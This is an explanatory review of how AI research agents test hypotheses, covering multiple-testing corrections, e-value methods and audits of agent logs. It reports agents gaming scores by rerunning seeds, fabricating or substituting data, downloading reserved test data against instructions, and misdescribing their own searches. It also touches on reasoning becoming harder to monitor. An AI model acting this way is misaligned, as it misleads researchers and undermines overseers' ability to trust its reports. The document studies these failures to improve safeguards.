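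Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents started with attractive claims and then gave them up, although seven of eleven collaborators had predicted cherry-picking or something like it.

Agents behaved worse when they had a score to beat. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that paper's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores, much as agents had done with random seeds in the weak-to-strong study. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

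Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. One of them, Fable 5.1, began to implement the published technique but abandoned it after several negative experiments. The technique was known to work, so either the agent had implemented it badly or its experiments were too weak to show the benefit. A researcher who saw only the agent's conclusion would have wrongly rejected the technique.

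### Checking by running the code

Agents are much better at finding mistakes when they can run something. The broadest evidence comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used language models small enough for others to rerun the work.

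Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents issued a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publishing. Across all the laboratories, only 22.6 per cent of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. These agents could clearly give up a hypothesis, at least in a community where negative results earned as much credit as positive ones.

One laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. When its referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that none of them fully matched its paper's claims. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer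 statistically significant.

Referees who read only the text did far worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost useless for telling whether the flaw was still there. A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data, which was a practical way to find out which ones mattered. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

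Agents can therefore do a lot of the checking that people have no time for, if they have the code and data. But they are not fully independent checkers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier notes that agents from the same model families shared blind spots.

### From numbers to claims

The same agents often misread correct numbers. In 68 per cent of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof that there was no effect, a mistake that *Null hypothesis significance testing* warns against. In a 2019 comment in Nature, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane reported that human researchers had made the same mistake in about half of 791 articles in five journals.

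Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between analysis and interpretation in Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a goal, then analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. They asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports by trying to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The scientists judged 85.5 per cent of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, compared with 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature and 57.9 per cent of those based on interpreting the two together.

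The last figure is 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 per cent. Interpretations are also harder to grade, because a scientist may reject one that a colleague would accept. The gap is probably real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

In one of its successes, Kosmos analyzed the data correctly but took its interpretation too far. Given data on the brains of cooled mice, it reproduced an unpublished finding that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical to the original team's. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were making nucleotides from scratch. But the data couldn't settle that question, because they recorded how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was producing it.

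Agents also mistake technical faults for discoveries. Some agents in the 936-agent study plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who had watched a few of those runs stop halfway would probably have suspected the limit.

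### Knowing what is worth finding out

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that agents in the 936-agent study did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. In a blinded comparison with 202 matched human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points out of ten higher for rigour. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This supports Ha's view that how people organise agents matters.

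For novelty, the agents' papers scored only 0.39 points lower. The gap was much larger in a comparison within one subfield, continual learning, which studies how models can learn new things without losing old ones. There, 90 per cent of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or the like, compared with 20 per cent of 125 agent studies. About 76 per cent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11 per cent of the agent studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, whose reviewers look for these things, while the agent studies had passed no such filter. Some of the gap must come from this selection.

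*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) avoids this problem by holding models to the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its own staff. None of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they may not be reliable reviewers of their own research. However, scores may be rising fast, as the leading models averaged 65 per cent in the previous round, a month earlier.

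Agents sometimes respond well to failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed. In the fourth, the agents tested whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot indicate that someone is trying to trick it into misbehaving. The answers did not, and the agents went on to explain why. Well-trained chatbots refuse harmful requests in nearly identical words, so their answers look consistent even during an attack. This explanation is more interesting than a bare null result, and an experimental conference for AI-written research accepted the paper. However, Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025) quotes a reviewer at the conference who found papers technically correct but neither interesting nor important.

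### Successes on problems with a score

The best results come from problems where a program can measure success. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a system that takes a problem, sets up the best existing methods for comparison, and invents and tests new ones without human help. Its solutions consistently beat the best human-designed models on problems from papers at leading conferences. Automated reviewers also rated its papers above the human ones, but that is much weaker evidence, because in the 936-agent study, all 21 set-ups in which an AI judged papers by their text alone failed a simple check that used text with scrambled words.

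In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) use teams of agents that organise themselves around different lines of investigation. The main figures come from Scripps AI Enablement. Starting from a score of 0.9777 on a task where lower is better, the teams found 7 improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while autoresearch found none in 100. The teams also found a better way to predict the effects of mutations in one protein. The same method, unchanged, raised the average correlation with measured effects from 0.657 to 0.700 across 217 sets of protein measurements, which makes it unlikely that the improvement was a fluke.

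These successes are compatible with the failures. If a program scores every attempt, an agent can reason badly about why an idea should work and still find one that does, because bad ideas score poorly and are dropped. Open questions have no such score, so errors in the agent's reasoning end up in the conclusion.

### Can a good outcome justify a bad process?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that if an agent leaves hypotheses untested and ignores contrary evidence, the process it followed can't justify its answer, even a correct one. An agent that correctly guesses that a solution contains silver has not shown that it does. A benchmark that scores only final answers gives that guess the same score as careful work, so the score is little help in predicting how the agent will do on the next problem.

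Duede's argument suggests that a later test can supply the justification the search lacked. Ding and colleagues similarly hold that automated discovery is trustworthy when an external verifier, rather than the model, judges the results. If a chemist confirms the silver with a separate instrument, the agent's guesswork no longer affects whether anyone should believe the result.

This reply works for claims that an outside test can settle, but many scientific claims cannot be settled that way. Anyone can rerun the experiments on six ways of detecting data drift and confirm that all six failed, but this would not confirm that every possible detector would fail. Support for that broader claim depends on how widely and carefully the agent searched, so a poor search provides almost no support. Confidence in an explanation likewise depends on whether somebody tried to rule out rival explanations,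 because these often predict the same result.

Ignored evidence matters for the same reason. Suppose the agronomist's agent finds that the treated plots yielded more and that most of them lay on wetter ground, but ignores the second result. A colleague who checks the yields will confirm them and still be wrong to credit the fertiliser.

Ríos-García and colleagues add that agents don't face peer review or risks to their reputations, which push human scientists towards good practice. The corrections and withdrawals in the 936-agent study suggest that people can build some of this pressure into a community of agents. But outsiders still need a way to inspect the process. Ding and colleagues found that 83 per cent of 24 research systems included public code, but only 38 per cent included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

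### Which steps to hand over

Agents are now better at running experiments than at any other part of research. Experiments still go wrong, as the overloaded service and the output limit show, and Epoch's newer models struggled to carry out a technique they probably already knew. But better software and models should keep reducing such errors, and agents can find many of them by running one another's code.

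Bad inference looks like the more serious weakness, because several teams found it with different models and different kinds of problem. Simple rules may prevent some of it. An agent's owner could require it to calculate the statistical power of each test in advance, and forbid it to discard a hypothesis after a test with low power. The owner could also have it run each experiment on a method already known to work. If the experiment can't detect that method's benefit, failing to detect a benefit from a new method is little evidence against the new method. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored written instructions, so software outside the agent's control would have to enforce these rules, as autoresearch keeps its scoring program out of the agent's reach.

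How badly agents judge what matters is less certain, because the evidence comes from two rejected papers, one organisation's standards and an uneven comparison with conference papers. If the weakness is real, people should keep choosing the questions and also decide when to abandon a promising line of work. At present, someone who runs an overnight search tends to look at the few changes the agent kept, but might learn more from the ambitious ideas it gave up in the first few hours.

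## What the record of failed tests says about a positive result

The hypotheses an agent abandons also affect how much we should trust the ones it keeps. Suppose the agronomist's agents test 200 soil additives, of which 20 raise wheat yields. Each test has a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05. The agents will detect about 16 of the 20 that work (0.8 × 20), and about 9 of the 180 that don't work will pass by chance (0.05 × 180). So the agents will report about 25 findings, of which about 9, or 36 per cent, are false. All of these findings have a p-value below 0.05, meaning that an additive with no effect would produce a result at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

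Someone who sees only the 25 findings can't tell how many are likely to be false. If she also knows about the 175 failures, she can make a rough estimate, even without knowing how many additives work. If none of the 200 additives worked, about 10 would still pass by chance, so probably no more than about 10 of the 25 findings are false. If the 200 tests had produced only 11 findings, chance could explain nearly all of them.

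### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the chance of even one false finding in the whole search is at most 5 per cent. But the stricter threshold cuts the power of a typical test from 0.8 to about 0.2, so the agents would find only about 4 of the 20 useful additives. In *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026), an audit of how AI systems choose experiments, the correction limited power more than noise in the data did. Less strict methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, but they also require knowing the number of tests.

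Many agents use no threshold and keep whatever scores best. Suppose an agent tries 700 variants, as many as Karpathy's agent did, and none has any real effect. The best will score about 3.1 standard deviations above average by luck alone. Someone who thought it was the only variant tried would put the chance of such a good score at about one in a thousand. The agents that picked lucky random seeds in the weak-to-strong study exploited the same effect.

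### The file drawer

Human researchers also lose track of failed tests. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal imagined an extreme case in which journals publish the 5 per cent of studies that succeed by chance, while the other 95 per cent sit in file drawers. In 2014 Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed 221 social-science studies run through one American survey programme. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the loss therefore happened before any journal could reject a paper.

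Registered reports, whose plans are reviewed in advance, reduce this loss. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

An agent can accumulate many unreported failed tests overnight, within a single project. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that runs many tests and reports the one that clears a threshold is p-hacking, whether or not it would describe its work that way. They add that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons the agent discarded.

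### Searching data with nothing to find

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this search produces false findings. They simulated data on 2,000 people in a job-support programme that had no effect on anything, then asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. The data included nine outcomes, each measured twice. If these 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result in 60 per cent of datasets. The agents could also choose which people to include and what to control for. These are the shares of datasets in which each model reported a significant effect:

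| Model | False findings |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |

The analyses themselves were sound. When the team ran programs that Luna had written for this kind of data on new datasets with no effects, the programs gave false positives only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time. The error came from how the agent had chosen the analysis, so a reviewer could check every line of an agent's final program and find nothing wrong.

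Asking for a compelling finding put some pressure on the agents, so these rates don't apply to every task. Sonnet 5.5 was given real data on minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. It declined because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

The agents often counted their tests. On the simulated data, Sol, Sonnet and Opus counted a median of more than 300 tests per report and corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests. But none of the agents ever gave the corrected p-value as its headline result, so someone who read only the headline would miss any sign in the full report that the finding was weak.

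Even a complete list of the tests an agent ran can be too short for a valid correction, which also has to allow for the tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. But when the team reran Sol on random parts of the data, at least a quarter of the runs settled on an analysis that was not among the 26.

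Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent instead. They reset it, give it random parts of the data and see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis looks significant:

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis, given that it looks favourable) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

The corrected p-value is λ times the original. An agent that ignores the results when choosing has a λ of 1, so its p-value doesn't change. For Sol's minimum-wage finding, the corrected value was 0.053, a much milder correction than 0.70. On the simulated data, replay cut Luna's false findings from 98 to 5 per cent, using 640 reruns for each finding. Replay also reduced power. A version with fewer reruns detected a moderate real effect about half the time, compared with 79 per cent for a test fixed in advance.

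An AI agent can repeat an investigation without remembering its first attempt, which a human researcher can't do. But replay requires the same model, instructions and tools, so it may be impossible once a company withdraws the model. It also can't correct for an owner who changes the instructions after seeing disappointing results. Only a record of the earlier instructions would reveal that change.

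Telling the agent to be careful is easier, but it works less well. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked agents whether they could forecast simulated investment returns. When the data contained no signal, they said yes in 16 to 44 per cent of cases. Liu then told the three commercial agents to say yes only if the result was significant at the 5 per cent level after accounting for everything they had tried. False positives fell to between 0 and 3 per cent, but the agents also missed more of the real signals. Detection of the strongest signals fell from 74 to 45 per cent for Opus 5.5 and from 59 to 6 per cent for Sol. Someone who adds such an instruction may not notice how many real signals the agent now misses.

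### Evidence that can be multiplied

A search often has no natural end. If a researcher keeps collecting data and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with POPPER, a system in which agents test one hypothesis through a series of experiments and may stop at any time.

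POPPER measures evidence with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null, at odds that would be fair if the null were true. Nobody can expect to profit from such a bet if the null is true, so a large payout is evidence against the null.

A gambler can put the whole payout from one bet into the next, which multiplies the payouts together. If each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far, the whole sequence is fair too. The chance that £1 will ever grow to £10 through fair bets is at most one in ten, no matter when the gambler stops. A researcher can likewise multiply e-values and reject the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting it at or below the significance level α.

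POPPER calculates an e-value from each experiment's p-value:

e = κ · p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

In one example, the agents tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. The published figures match a κ of 0.5:

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
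| Does the gene's activity rise and fall with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third experiment produced no p-value, but to give the final product it must have counted as a factor of 0.5, the same as a complete failure. At a significance level of 0.1, the product has to reach 10, which it did after the fourth experiment, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

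In tests on scrambled data where every hypothesis was false, POPPER accepted between 8 and 10 per cent of them, close to its 10 per cent target. The mathematics holds only if each experiment tests something that follows from the null hypothesis and the agent designs it without looking at the data it will use. When Huang and colleagues removed a check that each experiment was relevant, false positives on one set of problems rose from 8 to 34 per cent. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 78 per cent.

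The guarantee also depends on the agent counting its failures. If the agent had left out the first and third experiments, the product would have been about 123 instead of 31. The guarantee also covers only one hypothesis. If an agent tests 200 false hypotheses with POPPER, as many as 20 could be expected to reach the threshold of 10. A reader who sees only those 20 might think the evidence for each was strong. If she knows there were 200, she can require a product of 2,000 instead (200 / 0.1), which limits the chance of any false finding to 10 per cent. But she can't adjust for hypotheses that the agent dropped without recording. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work.

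### What auditors find in the logs

If the logs include the failed tests, auditors can use them to find out how an agent chose its results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this, on two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a program that sorts strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as accepting a string only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The researchers then checked for four flaws.

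Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each had to pick four of 20 benchmark datasets, whose names did not indicate their difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18 per cent of the time, or 47 per cent when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.

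To check whether two AI systems trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples the wrong label, so a method that hadn't trained on those labels could score only about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no sign that either system had done so. But some runs of The AI Scientist v2 still scored 100 per cent, because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up. It sometimes left this out of the resulting papers.

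Luo and colleagues let two systems choose between two equally good measures of accuracy, and arranged the errors so that results would look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently chose the measure that looked better. Agent Laboratory was influenced instead by the order of the measures in the instructions. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs.

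**Post-hoc selection.** To see how the systems chose which results to take forward, Luo and colleagues collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using the first two and save the test data for a final check. The team then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again:

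| | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Chose the same experiment, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chose the same experiment, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

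Only the test scores had changed, so they must have influenced the choice. A paper that reports the winner's test score as an independent check would be wrong, and nothing in the paper would show the error.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For post-hoc selection, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent, while false alarms barely changed.

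This result is good evidence that logs and code contain information that papers leave out, but the auditor's inaccuracy would make it hard to use. Across the four flaws, it wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the sound projects. If 10 of 100 projects had a flaw, it would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 27 of the other 90. The team had planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, and naturally occurring flaws may be harder to spot.

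The systems and the auditor date from 2025, and later audits have done better. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one of DiscoveryAgent's projects and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. They scored auditors on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.97 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report. But they were testing their own system, and each altered claim contradicted something in the record, which is easier to find than an unfair search behind an accurately reported result.

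They also describe an error that nobody had planted. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein task, against its instructions, and identified the round when it did so. The team restored a version saved before that round, blocked the download and reran the rest. Without the record, they would probably have had to throw away the whole project or publish an inflated result.

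Mismatches between claims and evidence seem to be fairly common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, checked accepted claims against the sources, code and experiments that supposedly supported them. In their own system, which requires evidence at each stage, 3.6 to 16.7 per cent of the links they checked had an unresolved mismatch, depending on the task and type of evidence. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.

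### What logs leave out

An auditor can count only the tests that somebody recorded. *Conformal Kelly* (2026), a study of investment methods, discloses how an agent searched for the best configuration. The results file has 47 rows, but the agent scored about 200 configurations, most of them in quick trials within an experiment. Someone who counted only those rows would set the Bonferroni threshold at about 0.001 instead of 0.00025.

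The record can also omit what people contribute. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system that saves every consultation between its agents, but not the researchers' conversations with colleagues or the interviews that taught the system one researcher's tastes. If a colleague mentions that an approach has already failed twice, the record may not include those failures.

An agent's summary of its own work can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agent Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. After its first analysis, Luna tried the same method on other outcomes and called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". On replay, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was significant. Correction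 raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained significant, but the agent's description of its own search was wrong.

The log may not contain the agent's reasoning either. Some companies supply only summaries of a model's written reasoning, and models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. Missing reasoning is a smaller problem for counting tests, because an agent has to run code to get a result, and software can record every run.

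Even information that is in a long log can be hard to find. In one of their comparisons, Queen and colleagues deleted a report's warning that a coding agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed the deletion.

Because logs are often incomplete, the best protection is a test that doesn't depend on them. *Conformal Kelly* argues that a large disclosed search followed by a small, preplanned test on sealed data is better evidence than an undisclosed human search of the same size. If the agent has never seen the sealed data and gets only one attempt, the final test needs no correction for the 200 configurations tried before it. The record then only has to show that the data stayed sealed.

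### Two discarded notebooks

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows how an agent can break the seal without anyone noticing. Meiklejohn, a programmer with a doctorate and years of research experience, wanted software that could name a song while the band Goose was playing it live. He gave an agent recordings, a goal and some rules, and let it choose and run the experiments. He calls all the data, code, reports and decisions from each long run a notebook.

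In the first notebook, Meiklejohn told the agent to keep training and test data separate, and it reported a clean split. The agent was learning to judge whether two recordings were of the same song, and it had split the pairs at random instead of the recordings. It could train on recordings A and B, then be tested on A and C. Recording A would then be in both sets, even though no pair was. When Meiklejohn corrected the split, the score fell.

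The agent also tried to detect improvisation, treating everything between the first and last 90 seconds of a track as a jam. Meiklejohn tested this on recordings that hadn't been used to set the detector's thresholds, and the detector repeatedly mistook composed passages for improvisation. This was enough to reject the detector. But results from flawed tests had influenced what the agent tried next, so he couldn't work out which of the earlier findings to keep, and he abandoned the notebook.

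For the second notebook, Meiklejohn had a written method that ruled out the 90-second shortcut and reserved 25 recordings for a final test. The first version of the code used the shortcut anyway. The agent also opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings in its analyses while it was still choosing its method. The recordings were labeled as reserved, but nothing stopped the agent from using them. Meiklejohn abandoned this notebook as well.

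He later found 1,120 files from the two notebooks still in shared storage. Another notebook, run after those two, had used 131 of the files to calculate a threshold, although removing them made little difference. The agent had kept no record of where all its files came from.

According to Meiklejohn, both notebooks came with clean code, persuasive charts and conclusions that sounded finished. An auditor who compared the reports with the written rules would have found that they matched. To find the errors, someone had to look at what the code did with each recording.

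Meiklejohn doesn't think the owner should have to do this after every run. He wants software to reject any split that puts the same recording on both sides, to keep reserved data locked until its release is logged, and to stop a run when the code doesn't follow the written method. These checks would have caught the errors he describes.

He then returned to the original goal and tried the software during a live show in August 2026. No earlier experiment could have used data from that show. The software named the right song at least once for 10 of the 12 performances, but it also changed its answer three times when it shouldn't have. He can't give an overall accuracy because the saved record of the show is incomplete.

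## Do records of dead ends help the next investigator?

Records of failed tests can also help whoever works on the problem next. Suppose the agronomist's records show that a double dose of fertiliser scorched the seedlings, and that plots already rich in nitrogen gained as much as the rest. Her successor can avoid repeating the double dose, and can learn that her hypothesis holds only up to a certain amount of fertiliser. Her paper might not mention why she dropped the nitrogen explanation and kept the one about water, but he can see the reason in her records.

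Nearly all experiments on records of dead ends use AI agents as the readers, and most measure how quickly or how well the agents complete a task. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a record helps anyone understand a result.

### What failed runs cost

Liu and colleagues argued for the Agent-Native Research Artifact partly because failed runs accounted for 90.2 per cent of the cost of 24,008 agent runs. According to an appendix, the runs covered 228 tasks, from very simple ones to the research tasks in RE-Bench, and a run counted as failed if the agent didn't reach a reference score. Agents failed in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of well-defined tasks and 73.4 per cent of runs on RE-Bench. Research tasks also take longer, so failures would account for much of the cost even if no agent repeated another's mistake.

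Liu and colleagues don't regard this money as wasted, because failed runs rule things out. They argue that it becomes waste when later agents rediscover the same dead ends, but they don't measure how often that happens. The nearest figure they give is that 14.4 per cent of all tokens (the units of text that models process) went on runs that reached solutions other agents had already produced. To avoid that, agents would need a record of what had worked as well as what had failed.

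### Finding failures and repeating results

The team tested whether agents could use the artifacts by asking 450 questions about 23 machine-learning papers and the seven RE-Bench tasks. One agent answered each question from the artifact, another answered it from a paper and its code, and a stronger model marked the answers. On 35 questions about failures, such as which approaches earlier agents had tried and why they hadn't worked, the agents with the artifact scored 81.4 per cent and the agents with the paper and code scored 15.7 per cent.

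Most of that gap arose because the agents that read papers had almost nowhere to find the answers. RE-Bench tasks have no published papers, so the team had a model write one for each task and deliberately leave out the dead ends. The 81.4 per cent is more informative because it shows that agents can find most of the failures in a well-organised record.

In a second test, agents tried to reproduce experiments from 15 of the papers. Agents given the artifact had a success rate of 64.4 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for agents given the paper and code. They did better on eight papers, about equally well on five and worse on two. But this test provides little evidence about dead ends, because the folders listed for the agents did not include the exploration graph, which is where the artifact records them. The comparison was also uneven, because the team had built each artifact partly from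 an expert marking scheme, which includes settings that the paper omits, and then graded the agents against requirements from that scheme.

### Five open-ended tasks

In the most direct test, two agents tried to beat a reference solution on five of the RE-Bench tasks. Each agent had eight hours, a $50 budget and the reference code. One agent also had a paper-style account of the reference solution, while the other had the full artifact, including the dead ends and partial successes of earlier agents. Liu and colleagues removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the reference, so neither agent could copy a winning solution.

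The agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five tasks. It finished ahead on three of them, and the agent without the record finished ahead on the other two.

In one task, a record of earlier attempts gave an agent a faster start, and the advantage lasted. The agent had to write a program that gets GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, to solve 165 programming problems in Rust. The reference program solved 21. An earlier agent had written its own library of solutions and tried returning one of those, instead of using GPT-3.5, whenever it recognised a problem. This solved only about 16 problems, so it was a failure on score alone, but the record listed it as a promising direction. The record also included a note that rewording the prompts had never worked well.

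The agent with the record was planning its own library within ten minutes. It solved 49 problems at its first full evaluation, after 161 minutes, and later reached 78. The other agent spent more than six hours adjusting prompts and got stuck at 39. Then it noticed an unused folder for example solutions, began filling it with its own, and reached 68 within an hour.

The record clearly saved time here, but a record can pass on workarounds as easily as legitimate methods. Both agents raised their scores by solving the test problems themselves, which does little to show how to get better answers from GPT-3.5.

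In another task, the record gave an agent only a temporary lead. The task was to speed up a program that computes a running sum over 100 million numbers on a graphics processor. The agent with the record took two techniques from it and matched the reference score after 11 minutes, while the other agent had no score until minute 37. At minute 48, the agent without the record noticed that all the test numbers lay between −10 and 10, so each could be stored in 8 bits instead of 32. This and one other change cut the data the processor had to move from about 2 gigabytes to half a gigabyte. The agent without the record took the lead after about 75 minutes and kept it.

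The agent with the record briefly considered 8-bit storage at minute 40 but never tried it. It kept working on a design the record recommended and spent much of the remaining time fixing errors in that design. Liu and colleagues think the best score reported by earlier agents also anchored the agent, so it tried to confirm that score as a limit instead of trying to beat it. In the Rust task, a similar limit did no harm because each new solution in the library added a point.

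A record contains only what earlier investigators thought of. No earlier investigator had listed 8-bit storage, and the agent that used it got the idea from looking at the test itself. An agent with a list of reasonable things to try can use its whole budget trying them.

The same thing happened in the other task where the record didn't help in the end, which was to train a language model without several standard components. The agent with the record built and trained one alternative design after another from its list, and finished with a score of 1.02 (lower is better). The agent without it chose one design early, trained that for eight hours, and finished with 0.69.

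These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the team repeated the two tasks with the older Sonnet 4.5, the agents with the record did better on both, scoring 0.27 against 0.64 on the running sum and 0.73 against 1.03 on the language model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent couldn't have come up with alone. If so, records of what 2025 models tried may do little to help the much stronger models of late 2026. The team proposes labelling each entry with the model that produced it, so that later agents can discount old failures.

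These results appear to come from one run per agent and task, so luck could account for some of the reversals. The confinement in both tasks also came mainly from advice about what to try, so a list containing only failures might confine agents less.

### Was the idea wrong, or the attempt?

Another of the five tasks shows that a list of failures can also confine an agent. A language model stored a row of numbers for each of the 50,257 pieces of text it could read, and someone had scrambled the order of the rows. The task was to repair the model. An obvious approach is to work out the original order. The agent without the record tried this after 19 minutes but gave up because its method matched the pieces of text to only 43 different rows. Five and a half hours later it tried the same approach again, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. The agent with the record never tried it,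 because the record listed it as a dead end.

The record saved that agent some repeated work. But the correct order uses every row exactly once, so a result with only 43 different rows mainly shows that the matching method was bad. Somebody might have found a better method, but the agent with the record had no reason to look for one.

How much a failure counts against an idea depends on how good the test was. For a test with a pass mark, the chance that the idea is right after it fails is:

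P(right | fail) = P(right) · (1 − power) / [P(right) · (1 − power) + P(wrong) · (1 − significance level)]

Suppose the agronomist thinks her fertiliser is as likely to work as not. If her trial with twenty pairs of plots shows no effect, the chance that the fertiliser works drops from 50 to 17 per cent. With ten pairs, it drops only to 39 per cent. A note that reads "tried the fertiliser, no effect" could describe either trial. The details of the test are therefore often the most informative part of the record, because the next investigator needs them to decide whether the idea deserves another try.

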